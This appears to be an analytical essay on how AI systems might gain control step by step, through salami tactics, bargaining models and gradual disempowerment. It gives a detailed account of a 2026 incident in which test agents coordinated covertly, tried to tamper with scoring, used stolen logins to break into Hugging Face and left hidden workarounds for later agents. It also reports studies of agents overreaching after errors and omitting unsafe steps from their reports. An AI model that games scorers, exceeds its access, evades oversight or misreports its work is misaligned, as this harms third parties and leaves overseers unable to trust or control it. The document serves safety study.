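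How much an exposure matters depends on whether it gets the system shut down. Over fifty steps, the system is exposed once on average. For the hospital buyer, this may lead to nothing worse than a refused request. But if the owners of the profit-maximising planner respond to exposure by deleting it, the planner has only a 36% chance of completing all fifty steps.

People may also become suspicious gradually, even if no single step gives the system away. Suppose a manager thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the buyer is becoming impossible to remove, and each change is 20% more likely if that is true than if it is false. One change hardly alters the manager's opinion. Fifty independent changes multiply the odds by 1.2^50, or about 9,100, which raises the probability to 90%. But if ten managers each see five changes and don't share what they saw, each reaches only about 0.25%, and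 nobody acts. The evidence is also weaker than it looks if the changes share an innocent cause, such as a year of late deliveries.

### When the same people check every step

The 64% figure holds only if each step carries an independent chance of exposure. In practice, the same auditors, with the same blind spots, may check all fifty steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they know what to look for. If they do, they catch each step 20% of the time; otherwise they catch nothing. The average risk per step is still 2%.

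| How detection works | Chance of at least one exposure in fifty steps | Average number of exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Each step has a separate 2% chance | 64% | 1 |
| One chance in ten that the auditors know what to look for | 10% | 1 |
| Everything depends on one fact, so they catch all fifty steps or none | 2% | 1 |

Correlation makes the system more likely to escape notice entirely, but it also means that exposures come together. In the middle row, alert auditors would catch about ten steps, and ten similar findings about one system look like a pattern even to someone who would have dismissed the first. A single finding might also lead them to recheck old records. A hospital group that wants a better chance of an early warning should therefore use several auditors who work differently, since a second auditor with the same training and checklist would add little.

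### Why no single slice justifies a fight

Strategists call gaining ground in small steps "salami tactics". Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on how states make threats believable, says children invented them. A child whose parents have forbidden swimming first dangles his feet from the bank, then stands in the shallows, then wades about. Each time, his parents have to decide whether the new step differs enough from what they have already allowed.

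Schelling explains that nobody can define a commitment in every detail. No country would go to war because a few drunken soldiers had strayed across its border. Every commitment therefore has a threshold below which it doesn't apply, and often neither side knows exactly where the threshold is. A state can look for it by doing something small, calling it an accident if anyone objects, and carrying on if nobody does. The hospital buyer doesn't need an excuse, because if a manager turns it down, it has only made a request.

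Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, defines the tactic as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis, changes that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept or reverse them. He models a state's choice and its rival's response, and illustrates the model with the American annexation of Florida and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine. The tactic appeals most when the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the change takes few resources to make and is hard to reverse, the rival has little fear of further losses, and the state expects more gains to follow. Maass adds that leaders don't need to plan a campaign in advance, because early successes can create later opportunities.

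The hospital buyer meets most of these conditions without trying. Withdrawing its authority would delay deliveries, and the managers have little fear of what comes next because the reason for each request is true. The buyer doesn't expect further gains, but it doesn't need to when each step brings its own reward. The comparison is weakest on consent, because the managers approved all fifty changes. The changes were faits accomplis for the public and for any minister who later wanted to reverse them, but not for the managers.

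In Maass's model, the rival gives way when it expects to lose more by retaliating than it would save in present and future influence. Suppose an AI makes fifty requests, each transferring influence that its managers value at £20,000, and refusing to go any further would cost them £100,000 in delays and quarrels. That is more than any single request is worth, but the fifty together are worth £1 million, so managers who foresaw them all would refuse the first. If they noticed the pattern only at the forty-sixth request and could not undo the earlier changes, they would gain nothing by refusing, because the influence they could still save would be worth the same £100,000 that refusing would cost.

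Salami tactics sometimes fail because the side taking small steps misjudges how much its opponent will tolerate. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union gradually increased its involvement in Cuba without realising that American tolerance had a limit, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident meant to stay below the American threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold can therefore help the defender too. He suggests that a country which can't mark every boundary clearly may benefit from a reputation for occasionally and unpredictably reacting more strongly than it needs to.

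The hospital managers could do something similar by choosing one request in twenty at random and reviewing everything the buyer controls before they answer it. Over fifty requests, they would have a 92% chance of doing at least one such review, and the buyer couldn't lower those odds by making smaller requests. More importantly, the review would measure how much the buyer controls in total. It would still be useless if the reviewers asked only whether deliveries had improved.

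A fait accompli forces the defender to decide whether to escalate, so Maass recommends that defenders try to leave that decision with the aggressor. A hospital could apply this by putting an expiry date on every new permission it gives an AI buyer. The buyer would then lose its authority if managers did nothing, and anyone who wanted it to keep that authority would have to argue for it. Expiry dates wouldn't help if managers renewed permissions as automatically as they had granted them.

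### Opponents who see where the steps lead

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that even far-sighted opponents often accept a first small loss. In his model, two states share a territory and can change the division in every period. State 1 takes what it wants, and state 2 either accepts this or starts a war in which the winner takes everything. Both states foresee that each concession will also weaken state 2 in every later dispute, because a state with more territory is more likely to win a war.

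In the simplest version, state 1's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. Let c be the cost of the war to state 2, counted in periods of owning the whole territory, and let δ be the discount factor (γ in the earlier formulas). In each period state 1 can take a slice of size

c(1 − δ)²

and state 2 will accept. By putting off the war for one period, state 2 saves a fraction 1 − δ of its cost. By giving up a slice, it loses that slice now and in every later period, which costs it the slice divided by 1 − δ. State 1 takes the slice at which the saving and the loss are equal. If c is 2 and the states start with half the territory each, the results are as follows.

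| δ | Share of the territory taken each period | Periods until state 1 holds everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0.02% | 2,500 |

Foresight makes the slices thinner but, in this version, doesn't stop them. With monthly periods and a δ of 0.99, the process would take more than two centuries. State 2 also gives up much less than it would if the territory had no effect on power. In that case, with a δ of 0.9, it would give up 20% at once, which takes ten periods here.

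If extra territory adds less to a state's strength, so that each additional percentage point raises its chance of winning by only half a point, the slicing stops at a stable division. State 1 ends up with 90% if δ is 0.9 but only 54% if δ is 0.99, so patience now protects most of what state 2 has. If extra territory adds more than proportionally to strength, a state with a large enough early lead eventually takes everything or nearly everything.

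Fearon also describes cases in which a state that cares enough about the future refuses to give up any territory. In one, the territory can't be divided finely enough, so the state rejects even the smallest possible concession, and either the division freezes or a war begins. In another, a small piece of territory brings a sudden jump in military power, as a river crossing or the Golan Heights might. Both states could be better off if one took the piece and promised never to exploit it, but the other has no reason to believe that promise.

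In the hospital example, letting the last clerks go corresponds to the river crossing, because it gives the buyer a great deal of protection against removal in one step. A slightly higher spending limit gives it little, so far-sighted managers might reasonably grant that. The managers could safely have approved dozens of the fifty changes if they had recognised the importance of keeping the last clerks and refused to let them go.

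Fearon's state 1 also needs foresight, because it has to know exactly how large a slice state 2 will tolerate. A system that learned only from results would have to find the limit by sometimes asking for too much, which works only if the other side refuses rather than going to war. Fearon's model also assumes that both sides know each other's costs, which real opponents rarely do.

Far-sighted people may even refuse a first step that they would like, because of what it could lead to. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) gives the example of an elite that rules through an absolute monarchy. The elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to introduce democracy, which the elite likes least of the three.

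Suppose absolute monarchy is worth 5 a year to the elite, constitutional monarchy 8 and democracy 2, and that constitutional monarchy would give way to democracy after a year. An elite that looked only at the next step would accept the constitution. One that looked further would compare 5 every year with one year of 8 followed by 2 every year after, and would refuse if its discount factor was above one half. The elite can refuse because the constitution arrives all at once. If it could hand over power in steps as small as Fearon's, it might concede gradually.

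A system can most easily do without foresight when its opponents lack it too. Managers who judge each request by the next month's deliveries will grant all fifty, and the buyer never has to predict their behaviour. Managers who look further ahead may still grant many small requests, but they will refuse any request that would leave them unable to refuse the next one. To get past them, the buyer would have to identify that request in advance and find a way to divide or disguise it, which requires planning.

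Refusing also has a downside. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin point out that people often resist changes that would make everyone better off, because they fear what might follow. A hospital that turned down every useful extension for this reason would leave some patients waiting longer for supplies.

### Allies who cannot see clearly

Opponents with foresight still need information. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) examines dictators who use their position to gain power at the expense of the allies who keep them there. The allies can try to deter this by threatening a coup, but they see only imperfect signs of what the dictator is doing. If they react to every bad sign, they will stage some coups against dictators who have done nothing, but if they wait until they are certain, it may be too late.

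Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, in which the ruler's allies can still remove him, from established ones, in which the ruler has gained so much power that the threat of a coup no longer restrains him. A dictator can become established through a series of gains that his allies missed or thought too small to fight over. After that, his allies may be unable to stop him even if they see everything he does.

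Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that institutions such as ruling councils and parties can help by making the people in power more transparent to each other. But these institutions restrain a ruler only while his allies could credibly rebel. An oversight committee for the hospital buyer would have the same limitation. It could read every log and check every permission, but once the hospitals could no longer run without the buyer, its members would have no credible threat to make against it. The managers also have less reason to act than a dictator's allies, who may want his job, because they gain nothing personally by challenging a system that makes their results look good.

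### Conquests without a detailed plan

Small groups have sometimes taken control of large societies while improvising much of the plan. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses three such cases to argue that an AI system might not need an overwhelming advantage to take over. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he finds them suggestive.

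Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and knew little about the Aztec empire. He made alliances along the way, entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When the governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then drove him out of the capital, killing many of his men. He came back in 1521 with tens of thousands of local allies and captured the city. Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, and Afonso de Albuquerque took ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

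Cortés could not have written out his campaign beforehand, and his success depended heavily on feedback. But he intended to conquer from early on, and he predicted what would happen if he took an emperor captive or sank his own ships. His case supports the idea that people with a clear aim can gain control by replanning as they go, but it is much weaker support for the idea that a system could gain control without aiming at it.

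Looking only at winners can also mislead. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors drove off a Spanish expedition to Yucatán and fatally wounded its leader. Pánfilo de Narváez, a commander whom Cortés had defeated, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico City eight years later. If each expedition had an independent 5% chance of success, an adventurer should have expected to fail, but societies facing twenty expeditions would still have had a 64% chance of seeing at least one succeed.

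Disease and local politics partly explain the Spanish conquests. Smallpox killed a large share of the people of Mexico during the war, and an epidemic had probably helped to start the civil war that divided the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that Afonso had no such help in the Indian Ocean, where people had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. Afonso's victories show that disease was not always necessary, but he captured ports, which is easier than governing an empire, and he failed to take Aden.

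The objection about allies is stronger. Most of the soldiers who captured the Aztec capital were Tlaxcalans and other local people who saw a chance to defeat an old enemy. They could hardly have foreseen three centuries of Spanish rule. An AI system could similarly gain power through people who support it for their own reasons, such as a minister who wants cheaper supplies before an election.

The Spanish also had better information than the Incas. Pizarro knew how Cortés had captured an emperor and could draw on what the Spanish had learned elsewhere in the Americas, while Atahualpa seems to have known nothing about the fall of Mexico eleven years earlier. Modern governments share news far more easily, so an AI system that tried the same approach in a second country would probably face people who had heard about the first attempt.

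### Control that nobody has taken

Some accounts of AI risk do not involve a takeover. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which an advanced system causes a sudden catastrophe, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure infrastructure and economic disruption, weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. No AI system has to seek power, and the harms may come from unrelated systems.

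Harms don't automatically accumulate, because societies also repair themselves. Suppose AI causes 5 units of new damage every year and institutions repair 20% of the existing damage. The total levels off at 25, so a society that can withstand 40 never collapses. But if the damage also weakens the institutions, so that they repair only 10%, the total rises towards 50 and passes the limit. The accumulative hypothesis therefore needs evidence that the harms reinforce each other or slow the repairs, not just a long list of harms.

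*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism of this kind. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems fill more of these roles, those institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to fear a strike, and it could adopt policies that make citizens matter even less to the economy.

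In such a world, people may lose control without any agent gaining power that it could use for some purpose. No AI needs to pursue control, so the question of whether trial and error can replace an AI's foresight hardly arises. Whether the result counts as a takeover depends on the definition. Humans could not take control back, but it would be odd to say that a collection of competing companies, agencies and machines had gained it.

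One objection is that people with reliable AI advisers would see the danger coming. If the systems did what their operators asked, a citizen could ask how a policy would affect ordinary people's influence over the next thirty years, and vote accordingly. This is a serious objection to any scenario in which nobody notices the danger, but a weaker one if people notice and still can't agree to stop.

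Suppose each of twenty hospitals can save £3 million by dismissing its clerks, but each hospital that does so makes the whole country more dependent on the buyer, which costs every hospital £500,000. An honest adviser would tell each hospital that it gains £2.5 million by dismissing its clerks. If all twenty do so, each saves £3 million but loses £10 million, leaving it £7 million worse off. This could happen even if the hospitals foresaw it, unless they had a way to bind each other. A law requiring all of them to keep some clerks would solve the problem, provided it was passed while the government still had a reason to listen.

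### Would early failures warn people?

A system that learns by trial and error has to fail sometimes, so people will probably see clumsy attempts before they face a successful one. Planned takeovers give less warning, because a good planner would wait until it expected to win. If people respond well to early failures, a step-by-step takeover could be much easier to stop than a planned one.

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how institutions respond. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Other incidents took longer to surface. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed three breaches by its models during tests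 that went back to April.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reacted by pausing some of their own work. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. But OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after identifying it as the company's first model to reach the critical level for cyber capabilities, though it restricted access to the most dangerous of those capabilities.

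OpenAI responded more strongly to another incident on 20 September. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported that the company would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, and Reuters (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a later version of Astra. Repeated failures apparently made the company more cautious, as one would hope if it was weighing the incidents together.

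Governments moved more slowly towards binding rules for companies. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on 29 September, covering internal controls and outside auditors. Two months is a short time for legislation, so this doesn't show that governments would never act, but a system that improved every few weeks could take many steps while they decided.

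The warnings had some effect, since the companies accepted pauses that delayed valuable products when nobody had forced them to. But the warnings came from break-ins, which had a date, a victim and a culprit that investigators could identify. As with Christiano's late penalties, punishing such incidents may favour systems that avoid the failures people notice.

The hospital buyer would never have produced such an incident. Its failures were refused requests and late deliveries, and managers dealt with each one by the end of the week. They would have had to look for a warning, for example with a yearly switch-off test.

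## What AI agents have done so far

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 left an unusually detailed record of AI agents gaining access that nobody had given them. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI let outside investigators read it. We can therefore ask what counted as success for the agents, how soon they saw the results of their actions, how far ahead they planned, whether their access grew, and which effects nobody could undo. We can ask the same questions about more ordinary cases, in which an agent couldn't open a file or load a web page.

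### From an impossible exercise to a break-in

OpenAI was testing the agents with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret piece of text. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. Over six days at OpenAI, the three analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to each other. They report an estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs don't allow the solution that the instructions require. OpenAI had therefore unintentionally given many agents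 an exercise they could pass only by cheating.

Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all of them could fetch software from the same internal store. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had used this store to communicate with each other in May. In early July, their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, investigated, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were leaving each other messages again.

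The main message board began that evening. One agent had been testing what the store would let it do and had found that it could create entries there. Seven hours later, after concluding that its exercise was impossible and realising that other agents could read the entries, it posted a request for ideas.

| Approximate hours after the first message | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| 3 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
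| 6 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 | An agent with the same exercise and a much larger budget takes over the first agent's notes and starts to coordinate the others |
| 35 | An agent finds working login details for Hugging Face |
| 54 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to release data that it should have kept private |
| 65 | Agents can run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers |
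| 75 | Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stop running at the same moment |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never took part, but their number made it more likely that one of them would start a board. If each of 30,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of thinking of it, the chance that at least one would do so is 95%. The others then only had to notice the messages and reply, which took far less ingenuity.

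When the first agent asked for help, nobody had proposed breaking into Hugging Face. Less than three days later, hundreds of agents were working on it. In that sense the agents improvised the escalation, but they still did a lot of predicting as they went.

### The check that didn't exist

Within hours of the first message, the agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any exercise without solving it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, an agent that submitted this answer would have received a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer didn't examine how the agent obtained it. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them.

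So the agents spent the next few days looking for a way to make a false answer look legitimate. Some tried to replace the exercise programs with easier ones, and others tried to tamper with the records or the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these attempts. Agents were looking for records stored there that might show how the scorer worked.

Simple repetition of rewarded steps can't explain the break-in, because an agent that didn't look ahead would have submitted the answer and passed. The agents broke in because they predicted an obstacle later in their task and tried to remove it beforehand, much as the profit-maximising planner predicts that its owners might switch it off. However, they looked ahead hours or days instead of ten years, and the obstacle they predicted didn't exist.

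Feedback would have corrected the mistake, but submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so no agent could learn from its own score. Before submitting, some agents tried to provide this feedback to others by leaving behind small programs that would report to the board on what the scorer did. Most of these attempts failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agent that left that program had already stopped, so it gained nothing.

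Other agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own runs. One agent tried to make its environment restart and said it would report back, but it never did. The others warned against repeating the experiment. The coordinator told some long-running agents to recruit volunteers with little of their budget left, since those had the least to lose. The group thus learned from a failure that was fatal to one agent, which is one of the substitutes for foresight described earlier.

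This cooperation had limits. The agent that first suggested reporting on the scorer deleted its own reporting program minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its own result outweighed the value of the information.

Feedback came much faster during the break-in. An agent could see at once whether a login had worked or whether it had reached a new part of the network, so it could confirm each step before trying the next. Participation rose with visible success. When an agent first showed that it could read private data on the servers, about 20% of those active on the board were taking part, and the share soon passed 90%. The agents had far less success with the imaginary check, which could give them no feedback because it did not exist.

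The coordinator came closest to the planner of the classic takeover story. It set two objectives, assigned different approaches to different agents, and sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. It also had its own reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face. It thought Hugging Face's computers might be running the exercise programs, in which case the agents could replace those programs with easier versions. It recognised that this was unlikely, asked other agents to check, and seemed to lose interest when they found no connection.

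That is planning with feedback. The plans were fairly short, each a prediction of the next few stages that lasted until results confirmed or contradicted it. None of the published reasoning describes control over people or institutions, which Carlsmith's definition of takeover requires.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

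| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset an exercise program | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

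These figures suggest that the agents were trying to get a high score, like the systems Mallen describes that seek reward on the current episode. That would explain why they paid so much attention to the scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next move, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from humans.

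The agents that gave up their own runs are harder to explain this way, since a system that pursues only its own score has no reason to help another. But many of them thought their score was already lost, because they had seen the answer through a shortcut and expected the scorer to notice. An agent that puts its remaining chance of success at 2% gives up very little by volunteering. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, and one of its researchers suggested that this could have made them treat messages on the board as instructions. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate that possibility.

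A simpler explanation is that the agents had no consistent aim and kept trying things until something worked. This fits much of the record. Many agents couldn't say clearly how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, and was behaving rather cautiously. But trial and error can't explain the long effort to satisfy the imaginary check, because no trial had shown the agents that such a check existed.

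Both explanations infer a motive from behaviour and written reasoning. A reader of Redwood Research's blog called score-seeking a plausible but unobserved motive, and added that extreme persistence in one security test doesn't establish a lasting drive for power, let alone that such a drive would end in takeover. Written reasoning is better evidence than behaviour alone, but it may leave out some of what influenced an agent's choices.

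The investigation had weaknesses too. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although some of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. The model made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and its analysis tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators had no access to the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

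Whether the agents needed foresight depends partly on whether training had rewarded their use of unauthorised message boards, which began during training in May. If runs that used a board earned higher rewards, training would have strengthened the habit, and the agents in July would have been repeating something that had already worked. If not, they applied general skill to a new situation, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes that an AI system will attempt only what training has rewarded. The public record doesn't show which is true.

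Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude in the worst training environments it could find. The resulting model, which Qi and colleagues called Hacker Opus, cheated on many kinds of test. But it behaved no worse than the ordinary version in conversations that didn't involve hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. However, the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

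This evidence suggests that a system can learn to cheat without developing a general ambition for power. It may misbehave only when it recognises that it is being graded. That limit is less useful in practice because businesses measure real work all the time, which can make it look like a test. The hospital managers check delivery times every day, and a system with Hacker Opus's habits might treat those figures as a score.

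Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, found that reinforcement learning can make models more inclined to seek reward as training goes on. But current models differ widely in this tendency, so it isn't an inevitable result of greater ability. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety. The probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 (the next most honest model) and 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on a different test by the security company Gray Swan.

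The tests measure different things, and Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of only 4.1% on the second test. Low rates are also less reassuring when a developer runs many agents. If 30,000 agents each cheat 0.8% of the time, about 240 will cheat, and they can find each other through a single message board.

### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

Agents in the Hugging Face incident often recognised that the break-in was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

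There were exceptions. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. It dropped the idea after a fourth agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

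Thorstad is therefore partly right to expect capable systems to have scruples, but the agents' scruples were too weak to protect Hugging Face. They seem to have worked best against actions that were clearly different in kind, such as contacting a stranger. Hundreds of agents accepted the smaller steps of an attack already under way.

The agents didn't inform on each other either. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, but none in which it tried to. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Edelman had suggested that separate AI systems with selfish aims would expose each other's misconduct. These agents had no incentive to do so and no channel for reports. The incident shows that such protection won't appear by itself, but it doesn't show how the agents would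 behave if developers provided an incentive and a channel.

### When an ordinary task meets an error

The Hugging Face agents were working on hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, and many had an impossible task, so agents may not go so far in everyday work. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) looked for what it calls accidental meltdowns, in which an agent responds to a harmless error by doing something unsafe, even though nobody has tried to mislead or attack it.

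Researchers gave agents seven simple tasks, such as summarising a file, running a short program or fetching a document from a researcher's web page. They arranged for each task to go wrong, for example because the file was missing or protected, or because the website temporarily refused further requests. Most runs used GPT-5, and the rest used other models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

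Jha and colleagues found at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 (64.9%) of 2,000 runs with an error. These behaviours included searching through unrelated files, weakening security settings, disclosing private information and making false claims about the results. In 406 successful runs of the same kinds of task without an error, they found one unsafe behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

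The 64.9% applies only to runs in which Jha and colleagues had caused an error. If similar errors occurred in one in ten everyday runs, and 64.9% of those runs led to unsafe behaviour, about 6.5% of all runs would be affected. The 64.9% also depends on where one draws the line between persistence and overreach. Language models did most of the labelling. A second model checked 150 of the runs labelled as containing unsafe behaviour and agreed with that label in 82% of them. Human reviewers agreed with the main labels more often.

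In one run, an agent had to analyse a data file on a public website, but the site kept blocking its requests. The agent tried other routes to the file, then searched the rest of the site and found the owner's CV and contact details. It emailed the owner to ask for the file (the email tool was simulated, so the owner received nothing) and went on searching the owner's public code until its time ran out. The original task gave the agent no reason to contact a stranger, but each failure led it to widen its search a little until it did.

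The immediate rewards look much like those in the Hugging Face case, on a smaller scale. The user's request defined success, an error message arrived within seconds, and the agent chose its next step in response, which required very little planning ahead. Developers have trained agents to be helpful and to finish tasks, and Jha and colleagues think developers have given too little attention to how an agent should behave when it can't finish one.

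Agents explored more after an error, taking two to three times as many steps as in normal runs. Among runs with errors, those with unsafe behaviour were longer on average. This doesn't prove that exploring makes agents more reckless, because a longer run also has more opportunities for harm. In runs with errors, about 67 of every 1,000 steps were harmful, compared with 0.4 in normal runs. If each step had the same independent 6.7% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step would be 50% over ten steps and 87% over thirty.

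Limiting the number of steps an agent can take would prevent some of the harm, but in a preliminary test by Jha and colleagues, it also made the agents much less useful. An agent that stops at the first obstacle is safe, but people want one that can find a file even if its name is slightly different from the one they gave. Letting the models reason for longer didn't reduce the unsafe behaviour.

More capable models may be less safe in some respects. Of the thirteen types of unsafe behaviour, the five that required the most skill and creativity became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The evidence is weak because Jha and colleagues ran fewer tests on models other than GPT-5. These models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may be better at stopping, getting round obstacles, or both.

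OpenAI has seen similar behaviour in its own work. According to the reader of Redwood Research's blog, a model told to post its results only on an internal channel spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted them publicly. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol moved login details between computers without permission to keep an ordinary data pipeline running. OpenAI said that the absolute rate of such behaviour was low.

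Small errors can have lasting effects even when an agent has no goal beyond its task. While Jha and colleagues were preparing their study, an agent failed to find a text file on a researcher's website, then read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One file contained a well-known set of safety tests, including requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security. The agent had not predicted any of this, and neither it nor its users could undo it by trying again.

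### Access that outlasts a task

A series of unsafe steps could lead to a takeover only if the steps built on each other, so that an agent, its copies or its successors started each new task with more access than before. Both sets of cases contain slight signs of this.

In a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, Jha and colleagues used a setting that makes an agent continue until it reaches a goal. The agent was looking for a data file that had never existed, and found that a block kept it from reaching certain websites. It stopped and recorded what it had found. When the setting made it continue, it got round the block, then saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents could read. Its final report mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions.

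The next agent to read that memory could start where the first one finished, without needing to explore, and might treat the instructions as a normal part of the project. The first agent needed no goal beyond its own task to make this possible. In Jha and colleagues' main results, about half of all unsafe behaviours were missing from the agents' final reports, so users would often have no reason to look for what an agent left behind.

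The Hugging Face agents shared thousands of files, developed conventions for dividing up work, and invented a way to prove which agent had sent a message. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. A later group of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the first group's method for proving identity. Knowledge and tools thus outlasted the agents that produced them, even though no agent had a goal that extended beyond the tests.

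Of the 100 agents, 66 showed interest in shared infrastructure or login details, which also gives some support to the argument about instrumental convergence. They were collecting access that might be useful for many purposes, often before they had a specific use for it. Turner and colleagues' theorems left open whether trained systems would behave this way, but these agents did, at least in an environment where access to computers was the obvious thing to seek.

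Most of what the agents gained was easy to take away. Hugging Face revoked their access on 13 July, about three days after an agent had found the first working login, although this could not take back the data they had already copied. Some of the remaining agents mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and waited for the service to come back, or told the board that the route was closed. Many others had already stopped running, probably because an outside process had shut them down. The incident is therefore little evidence of how well such a group would do against people determined to stop it.

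OpenAI erased the agents' earlier messages on 6 July, but they began to communicate again within about a day of the restart. The erasure destroyed what they had accumulated but left the model, the exercises and the shared store much as they were. People can therefore undo a particular gain and still have a system that will soon make it again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

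The hospital buyer would keep its gains more easily, because the managers gave them willingly and benefit from them. Hugging Face had every reason to remove the agents as soon as it found them, and no hospital or railway depended on them. A few days of stolen access can show that agents can escalate without a long plan. To learn whether they can keep power, researchers would have to follow systems with real authority for months or years and see what happens when people try to withdraw that authority.

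One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. There is some reason to take this seriously, because the agents were wrong about how OpenAI scored them. If they had known, they could have submitted their false answers on the first night. They would not have needed to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have seen unusually good results.
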